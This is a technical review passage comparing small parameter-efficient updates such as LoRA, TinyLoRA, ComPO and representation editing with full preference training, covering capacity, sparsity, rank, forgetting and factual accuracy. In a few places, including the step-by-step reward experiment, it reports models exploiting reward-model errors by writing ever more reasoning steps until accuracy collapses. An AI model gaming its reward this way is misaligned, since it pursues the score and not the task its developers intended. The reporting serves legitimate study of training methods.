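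These results don't show that 13 parameters are enough for preference training. A program that checks answers scores a given answer the same way every time, and a model that can already solve a problem may only need to do so more reliably. Preferences, by contrast, cover many qualities at once, such as tone, tact, accuracy and when to refuse, and can require opposite changes on different prompts. A reward model also makes errors that training can exploit. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of responses, as supervised training does, and TinyLoRA's results with supervised training were poor. Morris and colleagues say their findings may not apply to fields such as creative writing.

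*Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies TinyLoRA to a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot, to change how high the robot holds an object while carrying it. Carrying height is a matter of style, which makes it closer to a preference, but it is a single quantity that a program can measure.

### A sparse update to the output layer

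Some methods train or change more parameters than their descriptions suggest. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ComPO*, state that their method updates only 0.0002% of Mistral-7B, which would be about 14,000 parameters. The method, also called ComPO, changes the output layer without computing gradients. For each preference pair, it does the following:

1. Add a small random change to the whole output layer.
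2. Check whether the preferred response has become more likely and the rejected one less likely.
3. Repeat this 1,600 times for Mistral-7B, then add up the random changes, counting those that passed the check as steps to take and the rest as steps to reverse.
4. Set the smallest entries of the total to zero, which leaves about 1% of them, and move the weights in that direction. If too few of the random changes passed the check, skip the update.

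The stated percentage appears to be wrong. Mistral-7B's output layer has $32{,}000 \times 4{,}096$ weights, or about 131 million. One percent of that is 1.3 million, which is about 0.00018 of the whole model, or 0.02%. Chen, Chen and colleagues seem to have rounded the fraction to 0.0002 and added a percent sign.

Even the 0.02% figure applies to only one update. Which entries pass the cutoff depends mostly on chance, because about 1.2% of the entries in a purely random direction would pass the cutoff used for Mistral-7B. Each update therefore changes a different 1% or so of the output layer. If each of the 100 training pairs produced an update, well over half of the layer would have changed by the end.

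ComPO also doesn't start from an SFT model. Chen, Chen and colleagues first trained each model with DPO on pairs whose two responses differed clearly in probability under the reference model, then applied ComPO to 100 pairs whose responses had similar probabilities. In other experiments, they started from models trained with SimPO, a variant of DPO. Because ComPO was applied after ordinary preference training, its scores can't show that a sparse update could replace that training.

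The finishing step slightly raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate on four models, by 0.4 to 1.6 points averaged over five runs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, rose from 32.9% to 34.2%. The paper's main table gives 35.8% for this model because it shows the best of the five runs. On Arena-Hard, the average for Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 14.2% to 9.9%, possibly because its responses had become shorter.

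### Editing hidden states instead of weights

Representation editing leaves every weight of the language model frozen and changes its hidden states while it writes. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, trained a separate small network, called a value function, to predict from the last layer's hidden state how highly a reward model would score the response. Their loss also pushes the predicted value of preferred responses above that of rejected ones. When the model generates text, the method repeatedly adjusts the hidden state in the direction that raises the predicted value:

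$$u \leftarrow u + \alpha\,\nabla V(h+u).$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $u$ is the edit, $V$ is the value function and $\alpha$ is the step size. The method takes 100 of these steps.

The trainable fraction of the language model is zero by the usual definition, but the value function has about 33.6 million parameters, in two layers of $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ weights and a small output layer. A rank-8 LoRA adapter on the query and value projections of LLaMA-7B has an eighth as many. The edits also slow down generation. By a rough count, 100 forward and backward passes through the value function take about 6.7 billion multiplications, nearly as many as a 7-billion-parameter model needs to produce a token.

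Ashrafi and colleagues compared their method, Pref-CTRL, with DPO trained through a rank-8 LoRA adapter. For 1,000 prompts per dataset, three judge models compared each method's responses with those people had preferred in the original data. SHP is the Reddit dataset that Sidahmed and colleagues used for helpfulness. Each cell gives DPO's win rate, then Pref-CTRL's.

| Dataset and model | Llama-3.3-70B as judge | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B as judge | GPT-5.1 as judge |
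|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Vicuna-7B | 71.8% / 73.5% | 70.7% / 70.0% | 56.3% / 53.7% |
| SHP, Hermes-3-8B | 83.5% / 80.4% | 79.1% / 76.4% | 65.8% / 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | 85.1% / 82.9% | 89.0% / 85.6% | 81.2% / 74.6% |
| HH-RLHF, Hermes-3-8B | 86.8% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 84.3% | 75.8% / 73.6% |

DPO outperformed Pref-CTRL in ten of the twelve comparisons that Ashrafi and colleagues report, although they conclude that Pref-CTRL matches DPO. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, DPO led in all four comparisons, by 2.2 to 6.6 points. The choice of judge reversed the result for Hermes-3-8B on HH-RLHF, where Pref-CTRL led by 5.6 points with the DeepSeek judge but trailed with the other two.

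A better-tuned adapter might also have widened DPO's lead. Ashrafi and colleagues list a single setting for the DPO baseline, with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ and a $\beta$ of 0.1. The search in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* selected a learning rate 20 times higher.

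## Why a small update can be enough, and when it is not

Researchers offer three explanations for why small updates can work. The feedback may contain so little information that a few parameters can store it, the useful changes to a model may lie along a few directions, or full training may leave most weights unchanged. Much of the evidence comes from mathematics problems with checked answers, and it doesn't always carry over to preference training.

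### How much information a reward supplies

Thinking Machines Lab argues that reinforcement learning needs little capacity because each response earns only one score. In policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO, the update from one response is roughly

$$G = A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where the advantage $A$ is how much better the response $y$ scored than expected. The model wrote $y$ itself, so the gradient on the right reveals nothing about which responses the reward favors. That information enters only through $A$. If $A$ has $B$ distinguishable values, then

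$$I(G;R\mid\text{history})\le H(A)\le\log_2 B.$$

Here $I$ is the information the update contains about the reward function $R$, given the training so far, and $H$ is entropy. A program that marks answers right or wrong therefore supplies about one bit per response.

In one of the company's experiments, the model wrote 32 responses to each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters (2.6 million when calculated from the model's dimensions). Earlier research found that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, so even this smallest adapter can store roughly 16 times as much information as the rewards supplied. The company predicts that a low-rank adapter could also reproduce the result of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3 million responses,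 but has not tested this.

Its smaller experiments fit the estimate. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems. They chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining had included data that improves mathematics. They searched for the best learning rate at each rank, and even rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of reinforcement learning. A larger experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base on harder problems gave nearly identical learning curves for full fine-tuning and every rank. In both cases, the model learned to write longer solutions and check its own work. All of these experiments used checked answers.

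Supervised training supplies more information because the model learns from every token of the example. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models for one pass through an instruction dataset and part of a reasoning dataset, with adapter ranks from 1 to 512. High-rank adapters had nearly the same learning curves as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters followed the same curve at first, but then their loss fell more slowly, and this slowdown began sooner at lower ranks. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, an independent reproduction on Qwen3-4B, also found that LoRA could match full fine-tuning on small datasets, in both supervised and reinforcement learning.

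### What 60,000 preference labels would need

The same arithmetic applies to preferences. A label on a pair of responses has two possible values, so 60,000 labels contain at most 60,000 bits, which 30,000 parameters could store at 2 bits each. The useful information is probably less, because raters disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If they made independent mistakes about a shared true preference, each was right about 84% of the time, and one label supplied only 0.36 bits.

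However, preference training can supply more than the labels. The table shows some rough upper limits.

| Source of information | Most it can supply | Parameters to store it, at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 preference labels | 60,000 bits | 30,000 |
| 320,000 responses marked right or wrong | 320,000 bits | 160,000 |
| 320,000 responses with reward-model scores at 256 distinguishable levels | 2.6 million bits | 1.3 million |
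| The text of 60,000 pairs, at 250 tokens per response | 30 million bits | 15 million |

The reward-model row allows a generous eight bits per response because the scores are not binary, and a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B would still have enough room. The scores can't contain more information about people's preferences than the reward model learned from its labels and pretraining. Anything else the policy learns from them comes from the reward model's errors.

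The last row matters for DPO. It uses Thinking Machines Lab's estimate that memorizing text takes about one bit per token, which is far more than a model needs to learn a general preference. But DPO does learn from the text, as its gradient for one pair shows:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

Here $m$ is $\beta$ times the margin. At the start of training, $m$ is zero, so swapping the label exactly reverses the gradient. The label therefore sets only the sign of the update, and the two responses determine the rest. In PPO or GRPO, the model writes the responses itself, but in DPO they often come from other models or from people, and training on them can teach the model things unrelated to the preference.

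*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) tests how much of a DPO update comes from the labels. Altaf trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with the labels swapped in a random half of the pairs. The first model preferred the right response in 65% of held-out pairs and the second in 51%, about what guessing would give. Yet the two updates were the same size and had nearly the same spread over directions. Their 16 strongest directions overlapped almost as much (0.27) as those of two ordinary DPO runs with different seeds (0.28). Two random sets of directions would overlap by 0.02 to 0.04.

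This experiment studied preferences directly, though with one small model and fairly weak preference learning. It suggests that the size and rank of a full DPO update mostly reflect the text and the optimizer, so they are a poor guide to how many parameters the preference requires. The labels may have had a larger effect than these measurements can detect, because reversing the sign of an update could reverse the preference while leaving the update's size, rank and set of directions unchanged.

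Enough capacity also doesn't guarantee that training will find a good solution. In the DPO comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, a rank-8 adapter with 19 million parameters scored slightly below the SFT model when its learning rate was too low. If every response to a problem gets the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem at any rank.

### Intrinsic dimension

The information argument counts what the feedback supplies. Intrinsic dimension instead measures how many adjustable numbers the model needs to solve a task. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta measured it in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) by writing the trained weights as

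$$\theta=\theta_0+Pz.$$

The pretrained weights $\theta_0$ and the large random matrix $P$ stay fixed, and training changes only $z$, a list of $d$ numbers. Changing one of these numbers moves all the model's weights together along one random direction. The researchers repeated the training with different values of $d$ to find the smallest one that reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning, which they called $d_{90}$.

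For RoBERTa, a 2019 language model with up to about 355 million parameters, training some 200 numbers, each setting the size of a step in a random direction, was enough on a task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. If good solutions were rare and isolated, a random 200-dimensional slice through hundreds of millions of dimensions would almost certainly miss them, so the result implies that many different updates solve the task. $d_{90}$ also fell as pretraining went on and tended to be lower in larger models.

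The 90% threshold is less strict than it sounds. On this task, always giving the more common answer is right about 68% of the time, and full fine-tuning of the larger RoBERTa reaches about 90%. An adapter that scored 81% would meet the threshold with only about 60% of full fine-tuning's improvement over that baseline. Measured by improvement, it would fall well short of matching full fine-tuning.

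Later work supports the general idea, which was part of the motivation for LoRA. TinyLoRA uses fixed random matrices in a similar way to train as few as 13 parameters on checked answers. But the 2020 experiments used classification tasks, so their values of $d$ can't be applied to preference training, which changes the style and content of open-ended writing rather than a single choice between labels.

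Intrinsic dimension is also separate from the rank of an update and from the number of weights it changes. A 4,096 by 4,096 update with nonzero values along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere changes only 0.02% of the weights but has full rank. An update that adds the same nonzero number to every weight changes all of them but has rank 1. Training a single number could produce either update, so a high-rank update from full training doesn't contradict a low intrinsic dimension.

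### Which weights full training changes

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after full training. They covered seven algorithms, counting DPO and similar methods as reinforcement learning. Training left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged. The table shows some of the results.

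| Model | Algorithm | Training data | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | Preferences | 81.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | Preferences | 95.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SimPO | Preferences | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B | PPO | Mathematics | 80.8% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | GRPO | Mathematics | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | Checked answers | 86.0% |

The PPO result comes from a mathematics model, so the table has no example of PPO with a reward model for human preferences. Supervised training changed far more of the weights, leaving 6% to 15% unchanged.

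The changed weights were spread over nearly all layers and matrices. The updates also had almost full rank, 99.8% of the maximum for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model trained with DPO. LoRA instead makes low-rank updates that change nearly every weight in the matrices it adapts.

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether the weights that full training left unchanged mattered. They trained a model in full, noted which weights had changed, and repeated the training from the start with the others frozen. They did this with DPO and with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method, which they used to train on mathematics.

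| Method and test | Full training | Changed weights only |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, average of five reasoning tests | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| PRIME, 500 mathematics problems | 69.8% | 72.2% |

Training only the subset did at least as well as full training on every test, and the two DPO models ended up with 94.0% of their weights the same. But the DPO evaluation used logic, science and mathematics questions, so it doesn't show whether people or a judge model would like the two models' responses equally.

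The method can't reduce the compute needed for a first run, since it takes a full run to find out which weights to train. Two DPO runs with different seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance, so the set found in one run only partly predicts the set in the next. For an 8-billion-parameter model, 5% to 30% is still 400 million to 2.4 billion parameters, at least 19 times as many as in a rank-8 adapter on every matrix. Even if most weights don't need to be trained, this doesn't explain why an adapter with under 1% as many parameters as the model can be enough.

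DPO doesn't always produce sparse updates. When the preference pairs were unlike what the model would write itself, DPO left only about 7% of weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that training on text similar to the model's own is a main cause of sparsity, and that a KL penalty has little effect. In a GRPO test, 69.8% of weights were unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

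### Changes too small to store

Most of this apparent sparsity may come from rounding. Models usually store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. A change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's value tends to be lost in rounding. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. At a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, Adam would need about 26 steps in the same direction to change the stored value.

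Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured gradients and weight changes during GRPO training on mathematics. About 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same from one step to the next. The software kept a more precise copy of the weights, where small changes could build up until they were large enough to change the rounded bfloat16 value. The optimizer was therefore adjusting nearly every weight in the precise copy, although few of the adjustments immediately changed the bfloat16 weights.

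The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the test used. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For a weight near 0.001, the next bfloat16 number is about 0.000008 away, so this test can miss a real change. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues corrected for this in *The Path Not Taken* (2025) and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning with checked answers. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared.

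The researchers don't attribute the whole pattern to rounding, for two reasons. Training software keeps its most important calculations in a more precise format, and five models trained from the same starting point on different data shared far more of their visibly changed weights than chance would predict. Rounding may still explain part of this overlap, because all five models started with the same small weights, and a small weight needs only a small change to cross a rounding threshold. But some weights did seem more useful than others. Training only the weights that dominate a matrix's strongest directions gave the worst results, while training small weights outside those directions closely tracked full training.

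Altaf's experiments provide the clearest evidence about preference training. His first fine-tuning runs stored the weights in bfloat16, and 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. When he kept them in 32-bit precision instead, no more than about one in 100,000 stayed the same in any run, including full DPO. Full preference training can therefore change almost every weight, even if most look unchanged in bfloat16.

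Mukherjee and colleagues' subset test is still informative because, if the excluded weights did move by amounts too small to detect, freezing them shows that those movements weren't needed for the reasoning scores.

### How a low-rank adapter can match a nearly full-rank update

A rank-8 adapter can match the effect of a rank-4,000 update, even though it can't reproduce the update itself. This is possible because much of the update's rank may contribute little to the model's behavior.

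Some of the rank comes from the optimizer. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running measure of that entry's size, which can turn a low-rank matrix into a high-rank one. At its first step, Adam keeps only the sign of each entry. For example, a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $i-j$ has rank 2 at any size, but the matrix of its signs has full rank whenever the number of rows is even. Rounding also adds rank, because rounding errors look much like random noise. In the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, Altaf found that only 13% of the update's directions were stronger than rounding alone could produce.

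The usual way of measuring rank also counts weak and strong directions equally. Altaf compared two measures for several updates to Qwen2.5-0.5B and for a random matrix. The threshold count is the number of directions at least 1% as strong as the strongest one. Stable rank is the sum of the squared strengths of all directions, divided by the squared strength of the strongest. Altaf gives both as fractions of the maximum possible rank.

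| Update | Threshold count | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on instructions | 0.973 | 0.097 |
| DPO | 0.966 | 0.053 |
| Random matrix | 0.996 | 0.436 |

The DPO update looks almost like noise by the threshold count, but its stable rank is about an eighth of the random matrix's because a few strong directions stand out above many weak ones. The weak directions still hold much of the energy. It took about 54% of the directions to account for 90% of the energy, so a rank-8 adapter would be a poor copy of the update.

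Altaf also tested how much the tail matters in a real update. He took the difference between Qwen3-0.6B and its base model, kept roughly the strongest eighth of the directions, and deleted the rest. This removed 59% of the update's energy but lowered accuracy on 300 grade-school mathematics problems by only 4.2 points. The model normally solves about 62% of such problems. The choice of directions mattered far more than their number. When Altaf gave the base model an update with the same strengths but random directions, its accuracy fell from 59.5% to 5.8%. The real update includes all of the model's post-training, and the tests measure only mathematics, so they don't show how much of the tail is needed for learning preferences.

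Training an adapter should work better than cutting down a finished update, because training can adjust the remaining directions to make up for the missing ones. The adapter also only has to be right for inputs the model receives. If $h$ is a layer's input, a full update $\Delta W$ and an adapter have the same effect on that layer whenever

$$\Delta W\,h=\frac{\alpha}{r}BA\,h.$$

Two models can differ completely on inputs that never occur. They can also write equally good responses when their layers' outputs differ, because later layers can respond to a change in many ways.

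### Where capacity runs out

The best-established case where a small update falls short is training on a large supervised dataset. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on about 100,000 instruction examples and on about 20 billion tokens of unstructured text. In the usual low-rank settings, LoRA fell short of full fine-tuning. If each token supplies one bit of information, the unstructured text could supply 20 billion bits. A rank-256 adapter on every matrix of LLaMA-7B can store only about 1.3 billion bits, so it could run out of capacity long before training ends.

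The bit count is less reliable for smaller datasets. If 100,000 responses average 500 tokens, they contain at most about 50 million bits, which a rank-10 adapter could store in principle. Yet ranks of 16 to 64 were often too low for programming. The estimate of 2 bits per parameter comes from very long training on artificial data, so an adapter may stop learning efficiently well before it is full. Preference datasets are usually much closer in size to 100,000 examples than to 20 billion tokens, but SFT often comes just before preference training and may need the higher rank.

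Denser feedback should also require more capacity if the information argument is right. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford student report by Gernitis, tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with three kinds of reward. One checked the final answer, one used a reward model to score each reasoning step, and one compared every token with the predictions of a larger model. The table gives average accuracy over three seeds on 100 held-out problems.

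| Training | Final answer | Each step, at its peak | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 55.0% | 46.7% | 42.7% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 46.7% | 50.0% | 40.7% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 54.7% | 51.0% | 43.0% |
| Full | 55.3% | 48.3% | 42.0% |

Gernitis found no trend with rank and concludes that the amount of information in the reward doesn't determine the rank needed. The runs were probably too short to test this. Each had 100 steps of 16 responses, with at most 1,536 tokens per response, for a total of at most 2.5 million tokens. At one bit per token, that is about as much information as a rank-1 adapter on this model can store (2.2 million bits), so we would expect little difference between ranks even if the information in the reward did determine the rank needed. The test also had only 100 problems, so it could miss gaps of several points. Gernitis reports that every rank was within one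 standard deviation of full training, but with the final-answer reward, rank 4 was 8.6 points behind, about three standard deviations.

The step-by-step reward is the closest of the three to RLHF because it came from a reward model that could be wrong. Models learned to write more and more reasoning steps, until they ran out of space before giving an answer. Accuracy fell to about zero at every rank and with full training, so even limiting the update to a rank-1 adapter did not stop the model from exploiting the reward.

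The evidence on small models is mixed. Google's smallest PaLM 2 policy kept less than half of the gain on Reddit summaries with LoRA, and GPT-2 did worse with LoRA in supervised training. But rank 1 did about as well as full training in Gernitis's experiment on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Thinking Machines Lab found that, on a 1-billion-parameter model, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one supervised dataset and worse on the other. Larger models have lower intrinsic dimension, which is one reason to expect small models to need bigger updates. Of these results, only Google's concerns preferences.

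### When a higher rank makes training fail

In most of these experiments, raising the rank either helped or made no difference. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) found a case where a higher rank made training fail. They trained the Qwen3-8B base model with GRPO on 5,399 difficult mathematics problems with checked answers. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1, 77.3% at rank 32, 73.1% at rank 64 and only 4.7% at rank 128. Full training scored 77.3% with the same seed.

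Kazakov and Javat expected larger batches to give steadier updates, but they made the problem worse. Each run went through the data once, so a larger batch also meant fewer training steps.

| LoRA rank | 64 responses per step, 674 steps | 128 per step, 337 steps | 256 per step, 168 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78.1% | 64.0% | 20.3% |
| 64 | 73.1% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| 128 | 4.7% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| 256 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |

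A second seed gave nearly the same results for rank 64, so the failure isn't due to a single unlucky run. Sampling 16 responses per problem instead of 8 didn't fix it, and rank 256 still reached only 6.6%.

Lack of capacity can't explain the failures, since smaller adapters succeeded. The conference abstract for *Structure Over Scale* attributes the failures to degenerate solutions, in which high-rank adapters satisfy the reward without coherent reasoning. The measurements in the full paper don't clearly support this. The failed runs did concentrate their updates in relatively few directions, but the failed rank-256 adapter used more directions than the successful rank-64 one (effective rank 18 versus 14).

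Tuning is a more likely explanation. Thinking Machines Lab used the same base model and a similar set of problems and saw no collapse, but it searched for the best learning rate at each rank. Kazakov and Javat used one learning rate and $\alpha=32$ throughout, and they acknowledge that tuning each rank separately could move the point of failure. It isn't clear whether the shared rate was too high or too low for the larger adapters. Every method collapsed when they held the rate constant instead of warming it up and then lowering it, which suggests the rate was close to the highest stable value. But with the largest batches, adapters of rank 64 and above stayed near zero throughout, as if they had never started to learn. An $\alpha$ of 32 may also have been too low at rank 256, as it was in the supervised training in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*.

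Kazakov and Javat recommend two LoRA alternatives that restrict the form of the update. Both worked over a wider range of settings than high-rank LoRA did. Over three seeds, they averaged 74.4% and 75.1%, compared with 73.2% for full training, and the standard deviations were 8 to 11 points. Both scored 84.0% with the first seed, but the scores vary too much between seeds to show that the alternatives learn more than full training.

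The DPO results discussed earlier show no comparable collapse, although the rank-128 adapter failed in one run at the highest learning rate tested. A developer who raises the rank in preference training should therefore retune the learning rate, and should not take a sudden failure as evidence that the larger adapter can't learn the task.

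## What a matched preference score leaves unmeasured

Two models with equal win rates can differ in how well they solve mathematics problems, how many false statements they make, which requests they refuse, and how they respond to further training. Researchers have reported several such differences between small and full updates, but mostly after supervised training.

### Learning and forgetting

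Fine-tuning can damage abilities that the new training data doesn't exercise, which researchers call forgetting. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* measured forgetting in Llama-2-7B by how far its average score fell on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. The table gives that average after training on programming or mathematics, so a higher score means less forgetting.

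| Training data | Full | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured code | 54.5% | 61.7% (rank 256) |
| Programming instructions | 41.4% | 50.9% (rank 64) |
| Mathematical web text | 61.3% | 61.6% (rank 256) |
| Mathematics instructions | 55.9% | 56.7% (rank 256) |

LoRA kept much more of the model's earlier abilities than full fine-tuning after training on programming, but hardly more after mathematics. A model that learns less usually forgets less, so forgetting should be compared between models that have learned equally well. On programming instructions, a rank-256 adapter solved about as many test problems as full fine-tuning (49.8% against 49.7%) and forgot less. On mathematics instructions, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting. After training on a general chat mixture, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on MT-Bench, mathematics and knowledge, and forgot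 less in the longest runs.

Earlier comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning gave each method the learning rate that was best for learning the new task. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that this choice explains much of LoRA's advantage. At a lower rate, full fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less. When the researchers tested a range of rates and used the same optimizer as in pretraining, they could always find a fully tuned checkpoint that beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting. When they kept only the best rate for learning, they reproduced the earlier result.

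The adapter's settings also affect how much a model forgets. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, trained RoBERTa on six classification tasks and found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both were equally accurate. But LoRA forgot more when its learning rate was high. Adapters with $\alpha$ fixed at 8 also forgot much more than those with $\alpha=2r$, although both were equally accurate on the new task.

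Training only a small fraction of the parameters therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will forget little. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA substantially lowered scores on the model's original tasks, and that penalizing harmful weight changes recovered about 4 points. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) reached a compatible result in a simplified mathematical model of attention, where forgetting depends on the size of the low-rank change and the depth of the network.

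Full fine-tuning can also make a model's responses less varied. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* sampled 50 solutions to each programming problem and counted the distinct ones. The fully tuned model produced the fewest, the base model the most, and LoRA fell in between. The count is a rough measure because it treats two programs as different even if they differ by only one character. A win rate based on one response per prompt wouldn't detect this difference in variety.

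### Abilities after one-layer DPO

Zhu and colleagues trained one added layer with DPO and closely matched full DPO on most preference scores. They then tested some of the abilities the model already had. Varying their strength setting $\lambda$ shows how the scores change as the model moves away from the SFT model ($\lambda=0$). The mathematics scores come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and the follow-up scores from the second turn of MT-Bench.

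| Model version | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, follow-up | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 82.22% | 7.01 | 57.01% | 6.43 |
| One layer, $\lambda=0.5$ | 77.75% | 7.53 | 60.05% | 7.03 |
| One layer, $\lambda=1$ | 72.71% | 6.70 | 60.65% | 7.13 |
| One layer, $\lambda=2$ | 65.50% | 5.58 | 54.74% | 7.04 |
| Full DPO | not reported | 7.80 | not reported | 7.28 |

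On Qwen, one-layer DPO lowered the mathematics score by 9.5 points, far more than sampling error would explain on 1,319 problems. On Llama, the same method raised the score by 3.6 points. Zhu and colleagues give no mathematics score for full DPO, which might have caused the same loss on Qwen or a larger one. The Qwen result is therefore evidence that DPO can reduce a model's mathematical ability, but it does not show that training only one layer caused the loss.

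The loss on Qwen also varied by skill. Its score fell by only one point on MMLU, the knowledge test, and rose by two on a test of truthful answers. Some of the fall in mathematics could come from a change in how the model formats its answers, as in Li's DPO experiment, where the grader's format requirement changed the score by about 50 points.

On the follow-up questions, the one-layer Qwen model scored 1.1 points lower than full DPO. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to the preference data, which contained only single-turn conversations. This can't be the whole explanation, because full DPO used the same data and raised the score from 7.01 to 7.80. The one-layer model was trained with half the $\beta$ and may have moved too far from the starting model, since it scored 7.53 at half strength. On the other three models, one-layer training scored only 0.09 to 0.15 below full DPO.

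An extra pass of supervised training on multi-turn conversations also reduced the problem. The one-layer model then scored 7.39 on follow-up questions, above its SFT starting point of 7.20. Zhu and colleagues report no full DPO run from that starting point, so it isn't clear whether the gap with full DPO closed.

Even a much smaller update can damage some abilities. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B did worse on selected tasks after DPO with an added supervised term. The adapter had 1.57 million parameters, or 0.034% of the model, and the whole dataset had 647 preference pairs.

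### Factual accuracy

Sun and colleagues found that full PPO made a model's biographies less accurate, while PPO with LoRA barely changed their accuracy. They asked each model for biographies of 183 people and scored the answers with FActScore. FActScore splits a response into single factual claims, has a language model check each one against retrieved text, and reports the share that the text supports.

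| Model | FActScore | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 39.7% | 19.3 | 8 | 12 |
| Full PPO | 34.5% | 37.1 | 13 | 24 |
| LoRA PPO | 39.4% | 26.7 | 11 | 16 |
| LoRA PPO, no KL penalty | 38.4% | 33.9 | 13 | 21 |

The last two columns are approximate because they come from multiplying the averages. LoRA PPO also added about four false claims per biography, even though its FActScore stayed almost level. A user who wants fewer errors would still prefer the SFT model's biographies, although they also contain fewer true claims.

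Length explains some of LoRA's advantage over full PPO, but probably not all of it. A longer biography has to include lesser-known facts, which the model is more likely to get wrong. But the LoRA model trained without a KL penalty made nearly as many claims as the full PPO model and still scored 3.9 points higher.

The fully tuned model was again the single published checkpoint. It scored 4.9 points lower than the standard LoRA model, but the size of that gap is also uncertain. If accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 90% interval for the gap runs from about 0.6 to 9.2 points, before accounting for variation between training runs. The experiment is reasonable evidence that this LoRA model was more accurate than this fully tuned one, but weaker evidence that low-rank training protects accuracy in general.

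### Safety training

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, often reason less well after being trained to refuse harmful requests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that LoRA largely avoids this loss. They used supervised training, without preference pairs, to train three open models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on harmful requests paired with refusals.

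A separate safety model then judged the responses to 310 harmful requests and to a second, broader set. Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but lowered their scores on mathematics, science and programming. Rank-1 adapters on the feed-forward layers made them about as safe and kept their reasoning scores close to the original level.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman then looked for the smallest adapter that worked on the 14-billion-parameter model. Rank 1 gave the best trade-off between safety and mathematics, and nearly the best between safety and science. Adapting only the up-projection, one of the three feed-forward matrices in each layer, did at least as well as adapting all three. On mathematics and science, training 16 middle layers (17 to 32 of 48) worked about as well as training every layer, and on programming it was only slightly worse. Training blocks of early or late layers did clearly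 worse.

They suggest that a model needs to change along only a few directions to learn refusal, while full fine-tuning changes many more. The stable rank of the full update was about 40 to 100 in most layers. Their theory, for a simple linear model, bounds the damage to the old task by roughly

$$C\,\frac{\Delta}{d},$$

where $C$ is the loss of a model that has forgotten the old task completely, $\Delta$ is the number of ranks beyond what the new task needs, and $d$ is the stable rank of the old task's weights. With ten unneeded ranks, the bound is 8% of $C$ if $d$ is 118.5, but 65% if $d$ is 15.5. An ability that depends on many directions can therefore tolerate a rank that is too high.

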